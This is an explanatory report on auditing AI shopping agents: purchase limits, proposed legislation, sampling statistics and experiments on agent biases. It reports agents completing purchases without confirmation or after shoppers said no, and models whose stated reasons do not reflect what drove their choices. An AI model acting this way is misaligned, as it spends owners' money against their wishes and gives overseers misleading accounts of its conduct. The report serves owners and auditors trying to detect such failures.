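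Listing exact product codes would help if the agent were moving toward more expensive brands, because the first switch would fail the check. A sensible substitution when the usual coffee was out of stock would also fail, and the list would not detect a price increase on the same bag.

A budget works only if someone keeps a running total. Each shop sees only its own sales, so the wallet is the natural place to keep the total if every payment goes through it. Checking software may not support budgets yet. The list of constraint checks in one vendor's documentation, FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, includes merchants, payees, amounts and dates, but not budgets.

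A limit tied to current market prices would fit the problem better. Borthwick and Msebenzi propose limits that depend on conditions outside the purchase, such as whether a stock exchange is open or a wallet has enough money. An outside party signs a fresh statement about the condition, and the purchase goes ahead only if the statement confirms that the condition is met. In principle, a price-comparison service could sign a statement of a product's going price, and the mandate could forbid paying more than 5% above it.

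In the example, that rule would block the first purchase of week 11, when the price reaches $21.10 and the going price is $20. Unlike a budget, it would let the household buy extra coffee for guests, and it would adjust if coffee became more expensive everywhere. The proposal doesn't include such a price limit. Someone would have to build the service and match products across shops, and owners would need assurance that sellers weren't paying the service.

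### The AI AGENT Act

AP2 does not oblige an agent's provider to adopt it. The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a US Senate bill sponsored by Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would legally require consumer agents to keep some records. Warner's discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), published in June, would require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for a user and provide them on request, except for any that the user had told it to delete. The version he introduced in July would also require real-time, auditable records, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

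The draft would also forbid an agent from managing purchases in a way "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user". This ban could cover drift that breaks no written limit, and terms of service couldn't waive it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could remove companies that violate these duties from a register of approved providers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority and creating auditable records.

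The record duty has gaps as a tool against drift. It covers the actions an agent takes, which may not include the products it passed over, and it sets no period for keeping the records. The draft covers only agents that deal with online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, so it would not cover an agent that bought only from small coffee roasters' own websites.

The official entry for the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on July 21 and referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It appears to have gone no further by early December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

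Aashis Luitel, who studied data-breach records for a doctorate, criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring a chain of evidence across companies. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Luitel imagines telling an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but they don't connect the charge to the task.

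Luitel wants a record that ties the user's account, the agent and the task together, with limits specific to that task and a check before each action. Records would have to link across companies and show any later changes. AP2 supplies part of this, because its shared hash connects the order to the payment. In the shirt example, a shop that followed AP2 would also have refused the order unless it came with a valid Checkout Mandate. But the instruction "do not buy it" would still appear only in the agent provider's records, unless someone had turned it into a limit that the shop could check.

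Luitel's research on data breaches relied on names or numbers that identified the same organization from year to year. When those changed or failed to match, an organization's history broke into several incomplete ones. An investigation of drift has the same weakness. AP2's hash identifies a single order, so it can't connect a coffee order in January to one in December. Two purchases under the same open mandate both refer back to it, but if a household signs a new mandate every week, nothing links purchases from different weeks. An investigator would then need another way to recognize the same household, agent and product in every shop's records.

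## Auditing an agent's purchase log

Signed records can establish what an agent bought and what it paid, but someone still has to judge whether the purchases served the owner. Reviewing every purchase would cancel much of the benefit of delegating, so an auditor reviews a random sample and uses it to estimate how many of the other purchases served the owner.

The US government has long audited purchase cards this way. Federal employees use these payment cards to buy small items for work, and their position resembles a shopping agent's. They spend someone else's money, usually under a limit per purchase, and make too many purchases for anyone to examine each one closely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Auditors who follow GAO's *Purchase Card Audit Guide* assess the design of an agency's controls, then obtain the transaction data, draw a sample,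 collect documents, test the purchases and follow up on suspicious ones. For an agent's log, the steps would be:

1. Match the log against a complete list of payments.
2. Draw a random sample.
3. Judge each sampled purchase by a standard chosen in advance.
4. Estimate the error rate or average overpayment, with a margin of error.
5. Look for causes, and for patterns that no single purchase would show.

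### What the log needs to contain

| Field | What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The owner's words, the date and the limits in force | To tell a bad purchase from a vague request |
| Options seen | The products compared, with their pages and prices that day | To see whether the agent passed over something better |
| Option chosen | Exact product, size, quantity, seller and version of the agent | To compare like with like months later |
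| Price | Unit price, shipping, tax and discounts | To tell higher prices from bigger orders |
| Reason given | The agent's explanation, written at the time | To form a first guess about the cause |
| Outcome | Delivery, use, return or complaint | To find poor goods bought at a good price |

Payment data contain few details about what an agent bought. *purchase cards cut red tape but not spending*, an article from the watchdog group POGO, explains that agencies can get item descriptions, quantities and unit prices only through the banks, which have them only if suppliers submit them. A household's bank statement could likewise show $20 for coffee every month while the bag shrank from 16 ounces to 12.

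If the company behind the agent supplies the log, the household should check it against its own card statements before drawing the sample, because a purchase missing from the log cannot be selected.

### Why the agent's stated reason is weak evidence

The agent's explanation is the easiest field to read, but it may not describe what drove the choice. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models acted for imaginary customers and chose between pairs of options, such as two condos that differed in size, ceiling height and three other features. The researchers calculated from these choices how much weight each model had put on each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state those weights.

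When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini relied on their ordinary preferences, the correlations between their stated and actual weights were 0.46 and 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o's stated weights therefore accounted for about a fifth (0.46²) of the variation in its actual ones. Training the models to report weights accurately raised the correlations to about 0.7. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

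Other experiments plant a misleading hint in a question and check whether the model mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to a study in which models followed cues, such as a pattern in answer positions, without mentioning them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mentioned relying on hints less than 20% of the time.

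A log that stores only an agent's final explanation could lose relevant information, so keeping the intermediate steps may help. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 models had followed a misleading hint on an exam question. The reasoning text and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 19.6% to 94.7%. The study did not test purchases, so the rates may differ there.

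Even an agent's full reasoning can mislead an auditor. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents that used websites named the values they had been told to respect, such as sustainability, and discussed the trade-offs, but still tended to choose whatever was expedient and easy to justify.

An auditor can test an agent's stated reason for a purchase. If the agent says it chose a coffee because it was roasted recently, the auditor can remove the roasting date from the saved page and rerun the choice several times. If the agent keeps picking the same coffee, the date probably wasn't decisive.

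### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of all purchases are errors and the auditor picks n at random. The chance that the sample contains no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If at least 5% of the purchases were errors, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 59 would be at most 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. Statisticians express this by saying that a sample of 59 with no errors gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051.

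If an auditor checks n randomly chosen purchases and finds that all of them match the owner's intent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of mismatched purchases in the whole log is about 3/n. Getting that limit below 1% requires 299 matching purchases from a very large log. For a household's log of 500, about 225 are enough, because the sample includes almost half of everything the agent bought.

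When a sample of n purchases contains errors, the share with errors, p, is the estimate for the whole log, and the 95% margin is roughly 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) used a sample of 96 to represent more than 16 million purchases over $50. It estimated that 41% lacked proper authorization, evidence that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods, or both. The formula gives a margin of about 10 points, in line with GAO's published range of 31% to 51%. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the log's size, as long as the log is much larger than the sample.

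A simple random sample can miss most of the spending. Purchases above $2,500 made up 3% of the government's transactions but 44% of its spending, so GAO sampled another 96 from that group and estimated that 48% of the group failed. An owner whose agent makes occasional large purchases should check all of them, because a random sample of 59 from 500 purchases has only a 12% chance of including a single expensive mistake.

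All of this assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only a share s of errors, the chance of a clean result rises to (1 − sp)ⁿ. At s = 0.5, 59 clean purchases show only that the error rate is below about 10%, and at s = 0, a sample of any size looks clean.

### What counts as an error

Suppose the household whose agent slowly overpays reviews 59 of the year's 500 purchases and asks of each, "Is this item acceptable?" The coffee passes because it is the right kind and cost less than $30. The other 58 purchases also pass, as would the remaining 441. This question can't detect this kind of overpayment, so s is zero.

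A stricter definition of error gives a very different result for the same log. If any purchase more than 5% above the $20 price available elsewhere counts as an error, every purchase from week 11 onward is one. That is 400 of 500 purchases, or 80%, ignoring random variation in prices.

Purchase-card auditors have had similar disputes. In 2008 the General Services Administration, which runs the card program, objected that GAO had counted purchases as failures even if they were appropriate. GAO replied that it was testing whether the controls worked, and that without authorization it could not be adequately assured that a purchase was legitimate. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) examined 300 purchases of up to $3,000, 100 each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Veterans Affairs and all other agencies in the study. It estimated that 22% had incomplete approval records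 but only 2% were improper.

A September 2026 audit of the Department of Transportation led to two estimates that were even further apart, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Has a $123 Million Purchase-Card Problem. DOT Disputes the Math* (2026). The department's inspector general found that 45 of 107 sampled purchases failed at least one control, and estimated that such failures affected $123 million of the total $362 million in spending. The department preferred a figure of about $281,000, the value of ten sampled purchases that broke the rules on competition. The inspector general's figure was larger because it included more kinds of failure and extrapolated to purchases outside the sample. Both figures measure the value of the affected purchases, not the amount of money lost.

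An approved, fully documented purchase can still cost too much. GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2004), testimony on how agencies could save hundreds of millions of dollars, therefore discussed both tightening controls and using the government's buying power to get better prices.

### Pricing the same sample

The household could compare each purchase's price with an independent benchmark instead of passing or failing the purchase. Over the fifty weeks, the household overpays by $1,275 on goods worth $10,000, an average of 12.75%.

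A sample will not hit that figure exactly. Suppose individual prices vary by 10% around the trend, because of sales and differences between shops. The trend itself also spreads the excess from 0.5% in the first week to 25% in the last, which has a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Together these give

√(10² + 7.2²) ≈ 12.3 points for one purchase, and 12.3/√59 ≈ 1.6 points for the average of 59.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average. A typical sample would put the average excess between about 9.6% and 15.9%, or $960 to $1,590 for the year. Even ten purchases would usually reveal the problem, since their standard error is 3.9 points and the true excess is more than three times that. Asking whether each item is acceptable would miss the problem in all 500 purchases.

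To check whether the overpayment is growing, the household could draw 30 purchases from each half of the year. The true average excess is 6.5% in the first half and 19% in the second. The difference of 12.5 points is more than four times its standard error of about 2.7. Such an audit covers months of past purchases, whereas continuous monitoring is meant to detect the rise as it happens.

A larger sample does not correct a bad benchmark. If the household used a benchmark of $21 for goods available at $20, the average excess would appear to be 7.4% whether it priced 59 purchases or all of them.

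### Building an independent benchmark

Market prices are the easiest benchmark to apply. Each time the agent buys a bag of coffee, a program can look up the price of the same bag at several shops, and it can repeat this for all 500 purchases. The comparison shows whether the household paid too much for that bag, but not whether the household wanted it. If the agent switched from a $20 dark roast to a medium roast that costs $25 everywhere, the comparison would show no overpayment. It can also exaggerate overpayment if the lowest price comes from a shop that is out of stock or slow to deliver.

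In a blind re-choice, the owner sees the original request and the product pages saved that day, without the agent's pick or explanation, and chooses again. The new choice reflects the owner's taste as well as price. At five minutes each, 59 choices take about five hours. The main source of bias is that the agent decided which products to look at, and therefore which pages were saved. If it had stopped visiting cheaper shops, the owner would also be choosing among expensive coffees, so the auditor should add options from an independent search. The owner's tastes may also have changed since the purchase.

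A second agent could repeat every choice for little money, but it would not necessarily choose what the owner would. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents playing customers chose different products from human shoppers, yet rated their own satisfaction at 3.97 out of 5 on average. Models also differ from one another. When *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had several models choose among Amazon sellers, small Llama and Qwen models put more weight on price than the other models did, while a Mistral model put more on ratings. An auditing agent might therefore flag good coffee as too expensive if it focuses on price, or excuse an inflated price if it focuses on ratings.

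Errors that both agents share are harder to detect because the agents then agree. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* found that agents without instructions about values treated star ratings and bestseller badges as reasons to commit to a product. If a badge leads both agents to the same $25 coffee, the measured excess is zero. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, but this isn't guaranteed. The household can check by making a few of the same choices itself and seeing which agent, if either, it agrees with.

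The household could also make a random one in twenty purchases by hand, or 25 a year, as a benchmark. These purchases don't depend on the agent's searches, and they involve real money. But the household may shop unusually carefully because it knows it is setting a benchmark, or overpay because it is in a hurry.

Comparing purchases made by hand with the agent's other purchases is also imprecise, because one week's item may be bread and another's olive oil. If prices have a standard deviation of 40% between items, the average of 25 purchases has a standard error of 8 points, too large to detect a 12.75% excess reliably. A better method is to have the agent record what it would have bought for the same 25 requests. If the paired differences vary as much as in the earlier calculation, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points.

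Most households could sensibly combine automatic price checks on every purchase with blind re-choices for ten or twenty of them. The price checks would catch a seller that keeps raising the price of the same coffee, and the re-choices could catch a switch to a coffee the household doesn't want.

### Split purchases and other patterns

Some problems can't be detected by checking each purchase separately, however good the benchmark. One example is a *split purchase*, which breaks one purchase into parts to get around a limit. In a case GAO described in 2008, a Department of Agriculture employee bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with two checks for $25,000 and one for $7,811, because each check had a printed limit of $25,000. A shopping agent with a $30 limit per purchase could do the same by splitting $50 of coffee into two $25 orders.

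Random sampling is a poor way to find split purchases, because the sample may include one part and not the others. GAO instead searched the banks' data for several purchases by the same cardholder from the same vendor on the same day. Bureaucracy Times recounts a case from the Transportation audit that this search would miss, in which an employee had a vendor spread $24,591 in charges over several months to stay below a limit. An audit of an agent should therefore group purchases by vendor and product over days, weeks and months.

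Searches for suspicious purchases produce false alarms. In 2017, GAO followed up on 20 suspicious purchases, including seven possible split orders, and found none improper. Two payments to the same merchant on the same day, for example, were for maintenance on different military housing units. The auditor needs the original requests to tell two separate orders from one order split in two. The auditor also can't use flagged purchases to estimate an overall error rate, because they were picked for looking suspicious.

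People can miss a pattern of improper charges even when there are no other charges to review. GAO reported that a postmaster charged online dating subscriptions to a government card for 15 months. They were the only charges on the card's statements during that time, and the Postal Service approved and paid every one.

The auditor can group the sampled purchases by product, seller, week and agent version to look for the cause of overpayment. Repeatedly paying above market price for the same product from the same shop suggests that the seller is the cause, while overpayment that begins with a software update suggests that the agent is. If the auditor groups the 59 purchases in enough ways, some group will look expensive by chance, so the household can test its explanation on a fresh sample from the 441 purchases it hasn't examined.

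## What experiments with buying and selling agents have found

An audit may suggest that a seller or a software update raised a household's bills, but the household cannot check by repeating the year with the cheaper coffee listed first. Experimenters can run a similar test in a mock shop, where they change one feature at random and count how often the agent's choice changes with it.

Three problems can look alike in a purchase log. An agent may already be biased when it makes its first purchase, for example toward items in the top row. Its behavior may change during a long task, as earlier messages and purchases pile up in the text it works from. Or the provider may replace the underlying model, so the same request leads to a different purchase from one day to the next. Most experiments measure the first problem, because each trial starts with an agent that has no record of earlier trials.

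### Position, badges and price

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (August 2025), Allouah and colleagues showed AI models screenshots of a mock online store with eight products and asked them to buy a good one for a typical customer. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

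All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. But a product's position on the page and whether the store endorsed it also strongly affected their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

Allouah and colleagues converted these effects into money. In their statistical model, a product's appeal falls with the logarithm of its price at a rate βₚ, and a feature such as a badge adds an amount β_z. The price can then rise by a factor

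λ = exp(β_z / βₚ)

before the extra cost cancels the feature's benefit. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the store's "Overall Pick" badge, β_z was 1.060 and βₚ was 1.623, which gives λ ≈ 1.92. A product with the badge could therefore cost 92% more and keep the same appeal. The corresponding figures for other features were:

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
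| Top row instead of second row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures are rough because they rely on the fitted curve well beyond most of the data. About two-thirds of the random price changes were between a 26% cut and a 35% increase, far from a premium of 138%. The ranking of the features and the differences between models are more reliable than the exact percentages.

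An owner can correct some of these biases with an instruction. When the prompt told the agent to ignore position and prioritize price, a 10% price cut raised the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing a product by 165%, compared with about 18% under the ordinary prompt, and the badge lost most of its effect. But telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore position made no significant difference to their position bias, and the models still preferred certain places in the list when they read plain text instead of a screenshot.

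These models date from the first half of 2025, and later work suggests that position bias depends on how an agent is set up. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 sessions with five models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did and were less deterred by a low rank. Position affected the final choice mainly when the model was set to reason only briefly. A provider that shortened its agent's reasoning to save money could therefore make the bias worse without changing the model.

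### What a sales phrase is worth

Sellers control the wording of their own listings, and Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what a single added sentence is worth. They showed an agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, one of which carried a line such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers". They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent chose the product with the sentence at a price premium g, the sentence's *price-equivalent* is

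the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

Each product carried the sentence equally often and appeared first equally often, so a tendency to choose the first option would not distort the result.

The method reveals differences that a count of choices misses. Six of the sentences and framings won at least 95% of trials when the prices were equal, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The two measures could also rank them in opposite orders. For example, saying that nine out of ten buyers keep a product, when the rival's listing said that one in ten returns it, won fewer trials at equal prices than a low-stock warning did, but was worth a larger premium.

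For a $20 bag of coffee, 1.6% is 32 cents and 21.4% is $4.28. Suppose one seller had the strongest sentence on its page and raised its price by ten cents a week, while an identical rival stayed at $20. If the figure carried over to groceries, the agent would choose the more expensive bag more often than not for about 42 weeks. With the weakest sentence, it would do so for about three weeks. The household's overpayment would grow during that time even though the agent had not changed.

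That calculation goes beyond the evidence. Buecheler and colleagues tested choices of headphones and coffee machines, not groceries, and their 113,472 trials were separate choices, not a year of purchases from one seller. They ran the full set of sentences on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They also tested Jev, a model built to output the probability of each choice instead of text. Most of the sentences did not sway its choices, but the strongest claims about popularity did, so a different design did not remove the problem.

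Sellers can also learn by experiment what influences buying agents. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model a seller's sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product description without inventing features. A single rewrite made no significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and buying agent, but in the rest it could have a large effect. One phone cover's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases rose by 23.6 percentage points. A seller that kept trying new descriptions would probably find one that increased its sales.

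### The first offer in a simulated market

The store in these tests is passive, but some sellers will have their own agents. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market to study that case, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025). A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a catalog, questions the restaurants' agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The customers and businesses are synthetic, so the researchers know how much each deal is worth to the customer.

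The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favored the first proposal it received, and answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

An owner would have trouble noticing this bias. The agent returns with a suitable restaurant at a plausible price, and the owner's records might not show the better offer that arrived a moment later. The bias would also reward businesses for investing in fast replies over good food or low prices, which could make the available choices worse over time.

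### Missed details and skipped confirmations

Choice tests show what sways an agent, but usually not whether it bought what the customer asked for. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents bought the right item, using products from Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Each request matched only one of roughly 120 similar products. In the harder versions, another AI model played a shopper who began vaguely and gave details only when asked.

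GPT-5 did best but bought exactly the right product in only 33% of runs. With partial credit for partly correct purchases, its average score was 59%. Agents often got the category and price right but missed a detail such as the material, size or color.

The researchers also had GPT-5 classify the errors in Claude Sonnet 4's failed runs. Nearly 80% of the errors at the purchase step were purchases made without confirming the details or after the shopper had explicitly said no. This figure is a share of errors at that step, not of all purchases, and comes from one model and simulated shoppers, but it is relevant to how much an owner can rely on an agent to ask first. An approval screen outside the agent's control, like the one that payment protocols require when the owner is present, would stop an agent from completing a purchase without the owner's consent.

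Training can make an agent more likely to buy as well as more accurate. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that gave partial credit. In conversations with shoppers who had personal profiles, the share of runs that ended with a chosen product rose from 81% to nearly 100%. The share that ended with the right product rose from 14% to 28%, so more than 70% of runs still ended with the wrong one.

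Slightly newer models also struggled with difficult searches. For *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), 35 experts helped write requests with many conditions and verify which products met them. GPT-5.2 scored 17.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.8% on a measure that penalizes both wrong products and missing ones. The scores are low partly because the researchers removed questions that most of the tested agents could answer. Both models come from late 2025, and current agents may do considerably better.

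An agent may choose a different product than a person would without choosing a worse one. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, 40 people used Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, for two tasks each, such as finding a $400 monitor or a jacket for a hike. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated the tasks using a written profile of each person. It chose the same product as the person in one of the 80 sessions (1.3%). In one mismatch, the person chose an LG monitor and the agent chose an MSI monitor with the same type of high-resolution screen, and many people would accept either.

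The 1.3% figure is therefore weak evidence that agents choose badly. If the same people had repeated the task a week later, they might not have matched their own earlier choices very often either, and the figure would mean more with that comparison. The agents did converge on popular items more than people did. Among agents, 45% of selections duplicated another agent's, compared with 23% among people.

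### When the provider updates the model

Allouah and colleagues observed a model update by accident. While they were writing the paper, Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, the model they had started with, and replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reran some of the tests with the same products, prices and descriptions, changing only the positions on the page.

After the preview version was replaced, the agent's most frequent choice of toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft, and its most frequent choice of office lamp also changed brands. A Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by about 25 percentage points. The position bias reversed too. Being in the top row reduced a product's odds of selection by about 7% with the preview version but raised them by about 80% with its replacement.

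A household using this agent might have noticed a new brand of toilet paper, or assumed that the old one was out of stock. It would have had no reason to connect the change with an update, and the average price might have stayed the same. Comparing weekly totals could therefore miss a complete change in what the agent chooses.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues repeated their main tests in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row more strongly than before. The cause is unknown. An owner who checks only for announced updates would miss this kind of change.

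### Change during a long task

Tests that start a fresh agent for each choice cannot detect changes in an agent's behavior during a task. Detecting them requires following one agent through many decisions under the same instruction and scoring each decision against what the owner asked for. If the score falls while the products and the model stay the same, something in the accumulated conversation probably caused the decline.

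ShopSimulator offers some indirect evidence on whether agents become less accurate during a long task. GPT-5 bought the right product in 41% of runs when it received the full request at once, but in 29% when it had to draw out the details in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 did better in conversation, at 38% compared with 30%. These results show that longer exchanges make some agents less accurate. They don't show that an agent gets steadily worse during a task, because they compare two types of task and not the beginning and end of the same one.

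If a household's agent starts a new conversation for every purchase, only saved notes and the purchase history can carry a change in its behavior from one week to the next. The agent may still misuse those notes. Among the errors that Wang and colleagues traced to Claude Sonnet 4's use of personal profiles, 56% involved leaving out a known preference and 36% involved reading too much into one. An agent would drift through the second kind of error if it bought expensive coffee for guests, recorded that the household likes premium coffee, and then acted on that note every week.

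### What a before-and-after comparison can detect

Suppose an agent pays a percentage eₜ more than an independent benchmark in period t. Part of the excess is a bias b that was there from the first purchase, and the rest, cₜ, has developed since:

eₜ = b + cₜ, so e₂ − e₁ = c₂ − c₁.

Comparing an agent's purchases with its own earlier ones, adjusted for market prices, shows only how its bias has changed. If the agent overpays by 12% in January and 15% in December, the comparison shows the 3-point increase but not the original 12%.

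| Finding | Does a before-and-after comparison detect it? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias from the first purchase | No | An independent benchmark |
| Change during a long task | Yes, if it compares early and late decisions in the same task | A fresh agent of the same version, given the same request, does not show the change |
| Change when the provider updates the model | Yes, if the update falls between the two periods | Fresh agents of the old and new versions choose differently |

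A comparison can detect a change without identifying its cause, which may be a seller rather than the agent. Restarting the agent helps narrow down the cause, since a restart should undo whatever built up in a conversation but not the effect of an update. The restart must also clear saved notes, because a change stored there would otherwise persist and look like the effect of an update.

A provider may withdraw the old version, as Google did with the Gemini preview, so the company that runs the agent or an independent tester should save a few product pages and record the agent's choices on them before any update. With 200 runs on the same page before the update and 200 after, a rise in one product's share from 10% to 20% would be about 2.8 times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. A swing of 25 percentage points, like the Fitbit's, would be obvious. The test would not show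 which version served the household better.

### Whether owners notice a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people can tell when an agent has served them badly. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market for employees' second-hand belongings. Its Claude model interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then negotiated without consulting them. In the market where people exchanged the actual goods afterwards, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

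Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The volunteers did not know about this difference when they judged the results.

People whose agents used the weaker model, Haiku, got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The average price was about $20, so the Haiku buyer's disadvantage was roughly 12%, close to the 12.75% that the household in the invented example overpays over fifty weeks.

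People's ratings barely reflected the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with the Opus deals, but not by a statistically significant amount. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

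The ranking alone is too small a test to settle the matter. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result, so the test could easily have missed a moderate tendency to notice the difference. People may also have ranked the results by which items they got, not by what they paid. The nearly identical fairness ratings are better evidence, but they come from trades in second-hand goods, which have no clear market price. They may not carry over to goods like coffee, whose price a household could look up.

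In one respect, the volunteers had an easier task than most owners. They could compare what different agents had achieved for them because they saw the results of all four markets, whereas a household sees only what its own agent bought.

Asking the agent to negotiate aggressively did not help either, since buyers who did so paid no less than others. By contrast, telling shopping agents to prioritize price had a large effect, perhaps because comparing eight listed prices is easier than winning a negotiation.

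People steered toward a product may not regret choosing it. In two experiments with 2,012 participants, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book using an AI shopping assistant or a search page, with some books randomly marked for promotion. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people chose promoted books much more often when an assistant actively persuaded them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. When participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, those whom the assistant had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it. They may have liked the books just as much, or the $1 offer may have been too crude a measure to show a difference. Either way, an owner who is content to keep a purchase has little reason to return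 it or complain.

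## Returns, complaints and chargebacks as signals

Some owners object to what an agent buys, and their objections leave records even without an audit. Shops count returns, the companies that run agents receive complaints, and banks process chargebacks. If agents began buying more things their owners didn't want, these counts should rise. How far they rise depends on how many owners notice, how many of those object, and where they object.

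### What one unwanted purchase leaves behind

Suppose the household asks for unscented detergent and its agent orders a scented one. The household notices on opening the box and returns the detergent. The shop's website asks it to choose a reason from a list such as "wrong item", "damaged" or "no longer wanted". None of these fits, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. If the household picks "wrong item", the shop's data will show a packing error that never happened.

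The shop then refunds the $20. The bank sees the refund but not the reason for it. If the household also complains to the company that runs the agent, that company can compare the complaint with the original request, so the complaint is the most informative record of the mistake. Many owners would probably just tell the agent "unscented next time" instead of complaining.

If the shop refuses a refund, the household can go to its bank. According to *Mastercard Chargeback Rules*, a guide from Chargebacks911, which handles disputes for merchants, a customer who spots the charge on a statement should try to settle it with the seller before contacting the bank. The bank then files the chargeback with a reason code. Before the chargeback becomes formal, Mastercard gives the merchant a chance to respond with a refund or evidence, according to ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*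 (2026). A refund at that stage can end the dispute, so a count of formal chargebacks would miss it.

| The household's reaction | What it leaves in the data | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the detergent | Nothing | Nobody |
| Corrects the agent | A new instruction in the chat history | The household and the agent's company |
| Complains about the agent | A description of the mistake | The agent's company |
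| Returns the detergent | Product, date and a reason from a list | The shop |
| Receives a refund | Amount, date and the shop's name | The shop, the bank and the card network |
| Disputes the payment | Reason code, amount and evidence | The bank, the card network, the shop and its payment processor |

*Four stories about the same purchase*, a blog post by the software company TinyFish, argues that the customer, the shop and the bank usually give accounts of a purchase that overlap enough to settle a dispute. It argues that this overlap disappears when an agent is involved, as with the shirt in Luitel's example.

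### How banks code a dispute

A reason code turns the customer's story into a category, which determines what evidence the merchant needs to answer it. Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language*, from 2021, calls category 13 "Consumer Disputes", and SeamlessChex's *Visa chargeback rules* lists several codes within it. For Mastercard, Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* (2023) has separate headings for such problems as counterfeit goods and missing refunds. Redo's *The Mastercard chargeback reason codes a Shopify store actually sees* checked the edition of May 19, 2026 and found that older codes for unrecognized charges and undelivered goods had disappeared into two broader ones. An agent's mistake could end up in any of these categories:

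| What the household tells its bank | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't make this purchase" | 10.4, fraud without the card present | 4837, no cardholder authorization |
| "It isn't what the shop described" | 13.3, not as described or defective | 4853, cardholder dispute |
| "It never arrived" | 13.1, not received | 4853, cardholder dispute |
| "I sent it back but got no refund" | 13.6, credit not processed | 4853, cardholder dispute |

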